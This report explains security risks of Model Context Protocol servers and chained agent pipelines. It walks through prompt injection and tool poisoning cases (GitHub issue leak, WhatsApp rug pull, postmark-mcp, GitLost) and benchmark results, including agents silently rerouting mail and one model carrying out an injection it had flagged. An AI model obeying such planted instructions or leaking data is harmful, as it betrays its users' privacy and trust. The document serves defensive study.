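# Security risks of Model Context Protocol servers and multi-agent pipelines

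## How agents, MCP servers and chained pipelines work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or placing an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to such tools and to outside data. Companies use it to give agents access to mail, documents and internal systems. Some also chain agents together, so that one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The security problem comes from the text that agents read. An outsider can place a command in a document, message or tool description, and an agent that reads the command may carry it out with all the access it has. The damage depends on what that agent can reach and which other agents rely on its output.

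### The protocol and its spread

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to read from both Google Drive and a company database had to write a separate connector for each. In the summer of 2024 David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a common protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they built it over the next few months. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and other systems (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use one kind of plug.

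*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that Anthropic would give the protocol to a new fund under the Linux Foundation. It also reported 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build MCP clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, at least seven times the earlier figure. Downloads since launch had reached 5 billion, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year.

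Download counts overstate the number of users, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool-call counts are a closer measure of use, though the public ones are relative. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tracker, listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026. It could find no install count for two thirds of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the installs it could measure. So a few servers are very widely used, and little is known about the many others.

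In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) called MCP the de facto standard in its field and said that its "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

### One request, from question to answer

The MCP host is the application a person talks to, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host contains MCP clients, each of which maintains a connection to exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The Agentic AI Foundation divides what a server offers into tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that perform actions, such as running a search or calling another service. Resources are data for the model to read, such as files or records. Prompts are reusable templates for instructing the model.

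The software company Zuplo explains in its glossary of the protocol that the model decides when to call a tool, the application decides which resources to load, and the user picks a prompt. Zuplo adds that the server, not the user, defines the prompt's content.

In a harmless example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a briefing for tomorrow's meeting with a supplier. In practice, such a request can trigger calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive, but this assistant has only a calendar server and a document server. Each step depends on the context window, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. This text contains instructions and data together.

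| Step | What happens | New text in the context window | Who wrote that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each client asks its server what it offers | The host's standing instructions; the name, description and call format of each tool | The application's developer; the developer of each server |
| 2 | The employee types the request | The request | The employee |
| 3 | The model produces a call to the calendar tool, with tomorrow's date | The call | The model |
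| 4 | The host hands the call to the calendar client, which sends it to the server; the server looks up the date | None | No one |
| 5 | The server returns the entry and the host adds it to the window | The meeting's title, time, attendees and description | The supplier, who sent the invitation |
| 6 | The model produces a call to the document tool, which takes the same route | The call; the notes of the last meeting | The model; any colleague who can edit the notes |
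| 7 | The model produces the briefing and the host displays it | The briefing | The model |

At step 3, nothing has happened yet in the outside world. A language model on its own only produces text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MCP*), and the application around it turns that text into a call. The host can therefore check the call or ask the user for approval before step 4. Some hosts do, but the NSA found implementations with no way to record these approvals.

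By step 7, the context window holds text from at least five authors, and the employee wrote one sentence of it. The model uses the whole window each time it produces output. A tool description from step 1 can therefore affect the briefing, and so can a line the supplier typed into the invitation.

How much text accumulates in the model's context window depends on the host application. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, MCP covers only the exchange of context and does not dictate how an application manages what it receives. Hiraoku (2026), in *MCPはなぜ復権したのか*, a Japanese developer's account of the protocol's return to favour, describes applications that load only the tool definitions they need and filter results in code before the model reads them. This reduces the amount of text in the window, but the text that remains still comes from the same sources.

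Since November 2026, servers can also publish "skills", written guidance on how to carry out longer jobs with their tools, which Claude loads when a job calls for them. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) presents it as an advantage that skills update along with the server, so users have nothing to install. This also creates a security risk, because the guidance can change after a user has reviewed it. The NSA had raised a similar concern about servers in general in May, warning that once a user has approved a server, its operator can often change the server's capabilities or access to data without asking again.

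### Whose credentials a tool call uses

The call to the calendar server at step 4 needs somebody's authority, and the model has none of its own. In the common desktop case, a tool call runs with the permissions of the host process, according to the *MCP Security Field Guide* (2026), a handbook by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts. The tool can therefore open any file that the employee's account can open, and it also has access to any cloud keys stored in the program's environment.

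A remote server gets its authority from a credential. This may be an OAuth token, which a service issues after the user approves access on a consent screen, or a personal API key, a secret string that the user copies into the settings. At the analytics firm PostHog, the continuously updated *MCP leaderboard* has shown OAuth at 83.9% and personal keys at 16.1%. In both cases, the agent appears to the service to be the user.

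In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) treats the choice of whose authority an agent uses as a decision to make server by server. In the Google Cloud setup he describes, one query runs on a token issued on the employee's behalf, the agent reaches the BigQuery data warehouse under its own identity, and the backend sends email only after approval. Neither identity is safe by itself. An agent using the employee's authority can see only what the employee can, but for a senior manager that may be nearly everything. An agent with its own identity can have much narrower access, but anyone who can talk to it or get text into its input gains some influence over whatever that identity can reach.

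The NSA found that many deployments had no authentication, and that those with it often did not distinguish permission to read data from permission to create, change or delete it. The NSA wrote this before the protocol's July 2026 revision, which tightened the rules on authorisation.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the next token from all of them. Hosts label which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Developers train models to give some labelled parts more weight than others. This training changes how likely a model is to follow a given instruction but does not guarantee the outcome.

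Databases once had a comparable weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. This remedy isn't available for a language model, because it has no separate channel for such text.

A rule to ignore every command found in data would not work either, because users often ask an agent to follow such commands, for example a checklist in an attached file or the requests in a customer's email. Whether a sentence in a document counts as an instruction depends on what the user meant, and the model has to infer that from the same context window that contains the sentence.

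Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to treat this as a distinct security problem. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the chat box to get around a model's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves web pages, files or mail, an attacker can place instructions in that content without ever using the application, so that the model acts on them as if its user had given them. They called this method indirect prompt injection. They compared it to the most serious class of software flaw, because if retrieved text can steer the model, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program.

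They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on applications they built for the purpose. In one test, instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, influenced the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. The paper says planted text can arrive when an application retrieves it from a public page or code repository, when someone sends it by email, or when users copy it from elsewhere and paste it in themselves. The consequences it lists include data theft, fraud, and text that spreads like a computer worm, since an assistant that both reads and sends mail can pass the planted text on.

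These demonstrations used the models of early 2023. They showed that the attack was possible on real products but did not measure how often it succeeded. The paper's description of the weakness has held up. The weakness lies in how applications feed text to models rather than in GPT-4, and the description also covers text that MCP added to the context window after the paper appeared. Planting an instruction in a tool's description or other metadata is usually called tool poisoning.

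### Confused deputies, least privilege and trust boundaries

Suppose the supplier's calendar invitation carries such an instruction, and it leads the assistant to fetch a confidential price list and include it in a reply. The supplier has no access to the document store, but the assistant sends the document server a well-formed call with a valid credential, and the server correctly answers it. The supplier gets the list without any password leaking or any access check failing.

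Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The consultancy's field guide applies the term to the model, which selects the call that the host then carries out with its own permissions. Ordinary access control does little here because it can check whose credential came with a call but can't determine whose request the call fulfils.

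Access control can reduce the authority that is open to misuse. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task needs. To write the briefing, the assistant needs to read one calendar and one folder of meeting notes. It doesn't need the price list or the ability to send mail. MCP can help because a server can offer only a few narrow functions. Willison (2026), an independent developer, writes in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that he finds MCP tools easier to audit and control than an agent with a command line and an internet connection, a more flexible arrangement that he considers very risky. That advantage is lost if the narrow function runs on a credential that gives access to everything.

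The invitation also crossed two trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between components that should not trust each other without checks. It crossed the first when it came from the supplier into the company's calendar, and the second when it passed from the calendar server into the context window. MCP separates servers from one another. Its documentation makes each client responsible for maintaining security boundaries between them, and the calendar server has no direct connection to the document server. But the output of both enters the same context window, where text from the calendar can prompt a call to the document server. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), one of the protocol's core maintainers, traces its particular security difficulties to this pattern of a single client application with many servers. The NSA observed that servers with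 no direct link can still receive information that the client side shares freely.

### Pipelines and orchestrators

A multi-agent pipeline is a sequence of agents in which one agent's output is the next agent's input. In a purchasing department, one agent might read suppliers' offers and summarise them, a second might compare the summaries with the budget, and a third might place the order. Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. (Usage varies. The NSA applies the word to the MCP server, because the server matches incoming requests to tools.)

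Tools and agents are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic says the November 2026 additions let Claude work with an MCP server much as it works with another agent, by handing over a long job, answering questions along the way and collecting the result. A host may lack information about whether the server is a simple program or has its own language model and further tools.

Dividing work among agents can improve security by applying least privilege. The agent that reads strangers' offers does not need the authority to place orders. The gain depends on what the agents pass to each other, which is usually free text. If a supplier plants an instruction in an offer and the first agent repeats it in its summary, the second agent receives it as the first agent's output, with no sign that a supplier wrote it. The NSA lists this implicit trust, in which one agent accepts another's output as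 valid without verifying it, among the risks that established defences do not adequately address.

The risk is greater with an orchestrator because it reads the results of every agent below it and assigns their tasks. If it follows a malicious instruction, it can direct those agents to use tools that it cannot use itself.

### Blast radius

The blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or trigger after compromising one component. It is separate from the likelihood of a compromise. An agent that follows every planted instruction but can only write summaries may do less harm than one that follows one in a thousand but can make payments.

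A hypothetical small firm has an agent read its order mailbox and write a daily summary for a clerk. A dishonest supplier plants an instruction in an email, and the agent follows it. The firm then extends the agent in three stages, and the table shows what the same email could cause at each stage.

| The agent's access | The supplier can read | The supplier can change | The supplier can trigger |
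|---|---|---|---|
| The order mailbox, read only | Nothing, because no path leads out | The summary on the clerk's screen | Whatever the clerk does on the strength of the summary |
| Plus a file store, on the clerk's credentials | Still nothing, although the agent can now open every file the clerk can | Every file the clerk can edit | Work by anyone who relies on those files |
| Plus the internal purchasing interface, which sends suppliers their orders with a free-text note | Any of those files, by way of the note | Orders and delivery addresses | Purchases |
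| Plus a second agent, which pays invoices on the first agent's word | Also whatever the payment agent reports back | Payment records | Payments, on credentials that the first agent never held |

The combined risk is greater than the sum of the risks at each stage. With only the file store connected, the agent has no way to send documents to the supplier. A reviewer looking at the purchasing interface alone would see an ordering system with little worth stealing, but its note field completes a route for exfiltration, the movement of data to a place the attacker can read. Every file in the store is then within the blast radius, even though the store's settings have not changed. The second agent extends the attacker's reach to payments through its own credentials, so an inventory of the first agent's permissions would not include them.

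Keeping the purchasing interface off the public internet would not help. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes "tunnels" that connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without opening them to outside connections. Such a tunnel stops the supplier from contacting the interface directly, but the supplier's email still reaches an agent that is already connected to it.

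The firm could limit the damage at each stage even if the model remained just as easy to deceive. It could give the agent read-only access to a single folder. It could remove the free-text note from the purchasing interface, so that an order carries only item numbers and quantities. The payment agent could accept only an order number and look up the amount and payee in records that the first agent cannot alter. With these restrictions, the clerk would have to file documents by hand again and write to suppliers personally whenever a delivery needed explaining.

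## GitHub's MCP server and the public issue that exposed private code

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be private or public. Any GitHub user can file an issue in a public repository to report a bug or request a feature. Anyone can also read the repository's pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project's files. In May 2025, two researchers showed that an issue could lead an agent to copy private information into a public pull request.

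*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs, describes the demonstration. They set up a test account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details about the user. The user had connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Claude Desktop was running Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model.

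The attacker planted instructions in an issue in the public Pacman repository. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues, a routine task for a maintainer. Claude found the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories, which brought their contents into its context window, then opened a pull request in the Pacman repository containing some of what it had found. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

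No outsider lost data, because the account belonged to the researchers. They gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The published material was personal information rather than code, but the same attack could have exposed private code because the agent could read any file in those repositories.

### One credential for public and private repositories

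*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the attack did not exploit a bug in the server, and that the agent could access private data through the server because it was working on the user's account. Claude acted as a confused deputy, making valid calls on a stranger's behalf. The tool descriptions were genuine, so this was not tool poisoning. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

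The user's request required access only to the issues of one public repository, but the credential also covered every private repository in the account. A Microsoft article on controlling how data moves through agents gives the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can do anything the agent can do for its user. The table applies this rule to the Pacman issue under three credentials.

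| What the credential covers | Private data the agent could read | Where the agent could publish it | Other harm the planted text could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole account, as in the demonstration | Everything in the private repositories | A pull request in the Pacman repository | Unwanted changes in any repository the user can edit |
| The Pacman repository, reading and writing | None | Not applicable | Unwanted changes to the game |
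| The Pacman repository, reading only | None | Not applicable | A misleading answer to the user |

GitHub's "fine-grained" access tokens can be limited to a single repository, according to *GitHub Copilot Personal Access Token Permissions for MCP*, a guide by the software vendor Fast.io. The older "classic" tokens use scopes, which permit kinds of operation rather than access to particular repositories. In January, GitHub (2026) changed its MCP server to hide any tool that a classic token's scopes do not permit. This change would not have prevented the leak, because one broad scope covers reading issues, reading private files and opening pull requests.

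Narrow tokens are inconvenient. Someone with ten projects has to create ten tokens and switch between them, and an agent with access to one repository cannot copy a fix from one project to another. In the server's instructions, GitHub (2026) recommends minimum scopes and separate tokens for different projects, but leaves the user to set them up.

Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and proposes a rule enforced by software it sells, which sits between the agent and the server. Once an agent has used one repository in a session, the rule blocks calls to any other. This would have stopped the demonstration at the first attempt to read a private repository. The rule leaves the token's permissions as broad as before, and it applies only to tools on a list that someone has to keep up to date.

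An agent whose credential is limited to one private repository might still read public issues written by strangers in other repositories. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, a post by haulos on a personal blog, warns that the credentials GitHub gives to apps do not limit access to public repositories.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison described the case as a "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the disclosure, and set out the idea in full three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control) and a way to communicate externally. Willison argues that MCP makes this combination likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

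In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three: it could read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and open public pull requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security of its own agent product, later listed pull requests, along with issues and comments, among the places where a compromised agent could publish secrets.

Removing any one of the three would have prevented this theft. Blocking strangers' text would have defeated the purpose of the request, because the user wanted to know what strangers had written. But the request did not require access to private repositories or the ability to open pull requests, so the user could have given up either without losing anything.

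It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. The GitHub server has a read-only mode that would have prevented the pull request, but the same host may be connected to other servers that can send data. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by making a web request, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An agent with write access to the Pacman repository and no access to private data would pass, but a planted instruction could still make the agent damage the game's code. Meta's later Rule of Two counts the ability to make changes as well as the ability to send data out.

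Supabase, which provides hosted databases, describes a second case from the same summer in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The security firm General Analysis had shown that text stored in a Supabase database could lead a developer's agent to copy private records into a field the attacker could read. According to Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), the text arrived in a customer's support message, and the agent used a database role exempt from the rules on which rows each user may see. Supabase replied that those rules remained in force, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges. It knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect agents to production data. It also recommends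 read-only mode, which users have to switch on and which would have prevented the agent from writing the records back into the database.

### Approval prompts

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have stopped the GitHub attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. The firm gives no figure, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the claim as the researchers' suspicion. Supabase recommends keeping approvals on but tells its users to expect approval fatigue.

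Users' attention fades as they approve one harmless call after another. If an agent reads thirty issues one at a time, the user may have to approve thirty such calls before a dangerous one appears. The dangerous call may also look ordinary, because a request to read a file in the user's own private repository names a familiar tool and project and does not show that a stranger's issue led to it.

The final prompt in the demonstration would have been much more informative, because the user could have seen their own salary in the pull request before it went to a public repository. Reading a private file alone reveals nothing to an outsider, so a host that approved reads automatically and asked only before publishing would interrupt the user less often and still give them a chance to stop the leak. Supabase warns that an attacker may place the revealing part outside the visible area, so the prompt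 would have to show the full text.

Some products now ask users for approval less often. In his collection of posts on the lethal trifecta, Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In that mode, the agent carries out many actions without asking first.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub added several protections to the server over the following months, but didn't describe them as a response to Invariant Labs. In August, GitHub (2025) began blocking secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The blocking is on by default, and GitHub described it partly as a defence against prompt injection. It can prevent the theft of a password or key, which might give an attacker access to much more, but it wouldn't have blocked a salary or a plan to move abroad, because it doesn't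 classify such information as secret.

In December, GitHub (2025) introduced two filters for incoming text. The first is on by default and removes hidden text from issues and pull requests, such as invisible characters that a model would still read. The Pacman issue used ordinary visible sentences, so this filter would have left it intact.

The second, Lockdown mode, would have made a difference because in public repositories it withholds issues, pull requests and comments by anyone who lacks permission to change the project's files. But the user has to turn it on, and it is unsuitable for some common jobs, such as sorting issues from all users, which GitHub lists as a reason to leave it off. Lockdown mode has also had a security flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how the server could store one user's access rights to a repository and apply them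 to another user, which might let outsiders' text reach the model.

The server's default tools still allow the actions used in the demonstration. In June 2026, GitHub listed the repository, issue and pull request tools as enabled by default, and read-only mode as optional. A user who kept these settings and gave the server an account-wide credential would have had all three parts of the trifecta.

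### The same leak from an unattended agent

In 2026 GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows, which run an agent on GitHub's automation system in response to events in a repository. In *GitLost* (2026), a July report for the firm Noma Security, Levi tested a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue and reply with a comment, and it had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An issue in a public repository led the agent to fetch a file from a private one and post the contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

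According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, this agent also used GitHub's MCP server, and its token was read-only. The token did not prevent the leak because the agent could propose a comment for a separate program to post. That program limited the agent to one comment but did not check whether the comment contained material from another repository.

Several developers objected that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and the researchers had added a token with wider access, against GitHub's advice. MCP Directory accepts those facts but argues that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations have probably issued similar tokens, though it doesn't estimate how many. The objection is right about the cause, since a token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak. But GitHub's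 guardrails also failed, and they were meant for cases where an agent has too much access.

GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation about the risk of sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when the article appeared.

GitHub was already working on the underlying problem. In May 2026 its research group, GitHub Next, described a way to filter what these agents read by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it (*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*). For public repositories, the default setting now admits only content from trusted sources such as owners, members and collaborators, according to GitHub's documentation. By default, though, an agent can access every repository its token can reach. GitHub Next acknowledged that the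 filter could not prevent leaks between repositories, because the system labelled private data but did not yet stop an agent from sending it elsewhere.

GitHub Next's *Research & ideas* lists "enclaves", which the group announced on 2 November 2026. Enclaves let agents work on different repositories while limiting what they can pass to each other. An organisation could give public issues to one agent and private code to another. An instruction planted in a public issue would then have to pass through a restricted channel to reach the private code.

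## The WhatsApp demonstration and servers that misdirect an agent

The GitHub leak began when a stranger's text reached the agent through a legitimate server. The developer of a malicious server can reach the agent more directly, by putting instructions for handling other servers' tools in its own tool descriptions. These descriptions enter the same context window as those of every other server.

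Honest descriptions may also contain such remarks, for example to advise the model to use a neighbouring tool for certain jobs, so the remarks alone are not suspicious. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, and six of its nine false alarms came from sentences of this kind. A model that ignored all such remarks would use its tools badly, and MCP does not label descriptions in a way that would help the model identify the false remarks.

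Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". In one test, the code editor Cursor was connected to a trusted server for sending email and a second server whose only tool supposedly added two numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about outgoing mail. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and did not mention the change in its replies.

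### A description that changed after approval

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied the same method to private messages. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could list chats and send messages, and to a server of their own, which offered a random fact of the day.

When the malicious server first started, its tool had a truthful description, which the user could inspect and approve. At the second launch, the server kept the tool's name but replaced the description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. Under these rules, the model was to change the recipient to the attacker's number and add earlier chats to the message. When the user next asked the agent to message someone, the agent used the WhatsApp server's genuine sending tool to send the chat history to the attacker.

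The agent never called the fact tool. Blocking the malicious server's access to the user's files and network with a sandbox would not have helped, because the server only had to supply text. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent read the messages after decryption, as the user does.

Security researchers call this kind of change a "rug pull". Invariant Labs found that some MCP clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not tell them when it changed. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how four popular hosts, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, update their tool lists. Restarting the host is enough to make it fetch the current descriptions, which may have changed since the user last opened it.

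Cursor asked for confirmation before it sent the message, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and only the first part of the text. The chat history was to the right of the visible text, and the dialog had no visible scrollbar. To catch this, a user would have had to notice that the number was wrong or scroll through a message that looked complete.

The attacker could obtain any chats the agent had already loaded into its context window. The researchers tested this on their own set-up and published no success rate. The NSA later listed the attack among real-world MCP security issues and made clear that researchers had staged it.

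Two days after publication, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. A WhatsApp message from a stranger contained the instruction, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This version was somewhat harder to carry out. Invariant Labs suspected that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of their training. If so, an attacker can manipulate an agent more easily through a malicious server's tool descriptions than through a message.

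### The altered code in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark says it had an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Somebody else copied the code and published it there as "postmark-mcp". The security firm Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied an outsider on every email the tool sent.

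This attack worked without deceiving any model. The agent correctly called the email tool with a message the user wanted to send, and the server reported success. The server's code copied the message after the call, where the model could not see it. A model that resisted every planted instruction would still have leaked every email, and an approval dialog would have shown the right recipient and text.

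Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using the package and losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses about how many users were active and how much mail they sent. Paubox, an email company, puts total downloads before the package's removal at 1,643, which would include clean versions and automated downloads. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the altered version two days later. Those dates are hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. The number of stolen emails remains unknown.

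The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed could keep forwarding mail until users uninstalled them. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The known theft covered only mail sent through this tool. The potential damage was greater, because a local server usually runs with the user's own permissions, so the developer could have added a line that read the user's files instead.

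### How often poisoned descriptions work

Neither case shows how often a model obeys a poisoned description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this. They wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test case combined a harmless user request with one poisoned tool, whose description they added to the server's genuine ones. They tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

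The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model produced a call to a genuine tool and that call would have done what the attacker wanted. They counted it as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because such a call would be easier to notice. The average success rate was 36.5%, with a range from 5.1% for a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

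The most successful attacks kept the user's task but changed one detail of the call, such as the recipient of an email. They worked in 46.7% of cases on average. The WhatsApp description used the same approach.

Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had overlooked the instruction. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, which they attributed to better instruction-following. Turning on reasoning in one Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

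MCPTox tested models that are now old, and it recorded the calls they produced without carrying them out. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test in July 2026 and published it in November. They combined 18 models with 12 set-ups: 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. They tested each combination on 45 attack scenarios. The agents ran real tools in a workspace with a planted secret, and a separate server logged anything that reached the attacker's address.

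The attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9% overall. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 of them. That count understates the danger because in about half of the successful runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call in this test. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
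|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The two averages do not show a trend, because the tests used different models and scenarios and counted success differently. The 2026 results weaken the link between capability and vulnerability. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the providers' safety training is the most likely explanation.

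The lowest rates need some caution. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. For Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter stopped some runs before the model produced any output, and the researchers excluded them. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise its rate to 13.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out. A host therefore cannot assume that a model has stopped just because it gave a warning.

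The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, and none checked tool descriptions or detected changes to them. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block several scenarios.

### Harmless servers in risky combinations

An attacker who poisons a description can misuse only the tools that the agent already has, so the danger depends on which other servers the user has connected. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues looked for three capabilities in 1,360 public servers: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. These correspond closely to Willison's lethal trifecta. They used a language model to classify 12,230 tools by their descriptions, then ran the suspicious ones and checked the results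 by hand.

They confirmed at least one of the capabilities in 370 servers, or 27.2%. Only nine servers combined two or more, and two had all three. Someone reviewing servers one at a time would therefore find almost none with the full trifecta, even though a user could assemble it by connecting three servers with a different capability each.

These counts are probably too low. The tests confirmed 1,062 of the 5,666 tools that looked risky from their descriptions. About 30% of the servers required outside-service access tokens that the researchers could not easily obtain.

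Zhao and colleagues then built ten combinations of popular tools, nine of them drawn from different servers. They placed instructions in outside content, let Cursor run without approvals, and tested each combination ten times. Nine combinations leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. In a further test of one combination, no attempt succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the servers in these experiments was malicious, but a malicious server could exploit the same combinations through its description.

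Openly poisoned servers seem to have been rare. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Among the servers from four of those registries, their scanner found 18 with suspicious descriptions and 833 with exploitable coding flaws. A server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, which showed a harmless description at first, could have passed a check of its description.

The servers on offer also change quickly. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered six marketplaces, found that more than half of the ecosystem was placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related addresses on the internet in May 2026, but its own searches in July confirmed only about 640 active servers. The number it could confirm fell from 464 to 296 within 72 hours. Li and Gao point out that when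 a project is deleted, attackers can sometimes take over its old address while a registry still links to it.

### Pinning, signing, registries and fresh consent

The table shows whether four common remedies would have stopped each attack if the user had already had them in place.

| Remedy | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned package version | No | Yes, for users who had pinned a clean version |
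| Fresh consent after a description changes | Yes, if the user read the new text and refused it | No |
| Signed tool definitions | No, unless a new definition also required fresh consent | No |
| Registry that verifies publishers | No | Yes, if it admitted only Postmark's own server under that name |

Pinning a version means telling the host to keep running one release of a package instead of fetching the latest. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would never have run the added line, but someone who first installed version 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept running that line. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review each new release. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the same program supplied both descriptions, so pinning its version would have changed nothing. With a remote server, the user has no package to pin, because the operator controls the code.

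The host can pin the description instead. It stores a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes, and checks the current description against it at each connection. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first report. In the WhatsApp case, the host would have detected the change at the second launch and could have blocked the tool until the user approved the new text. An attentive user would have wondered why a tool for daily facts had rules about WhatsApp. But honest developers also reword their descriptions, so these requests could also cause approval fatigue. Pinning the description would not have detected the change in postmark-mcp, because only the code had changed.

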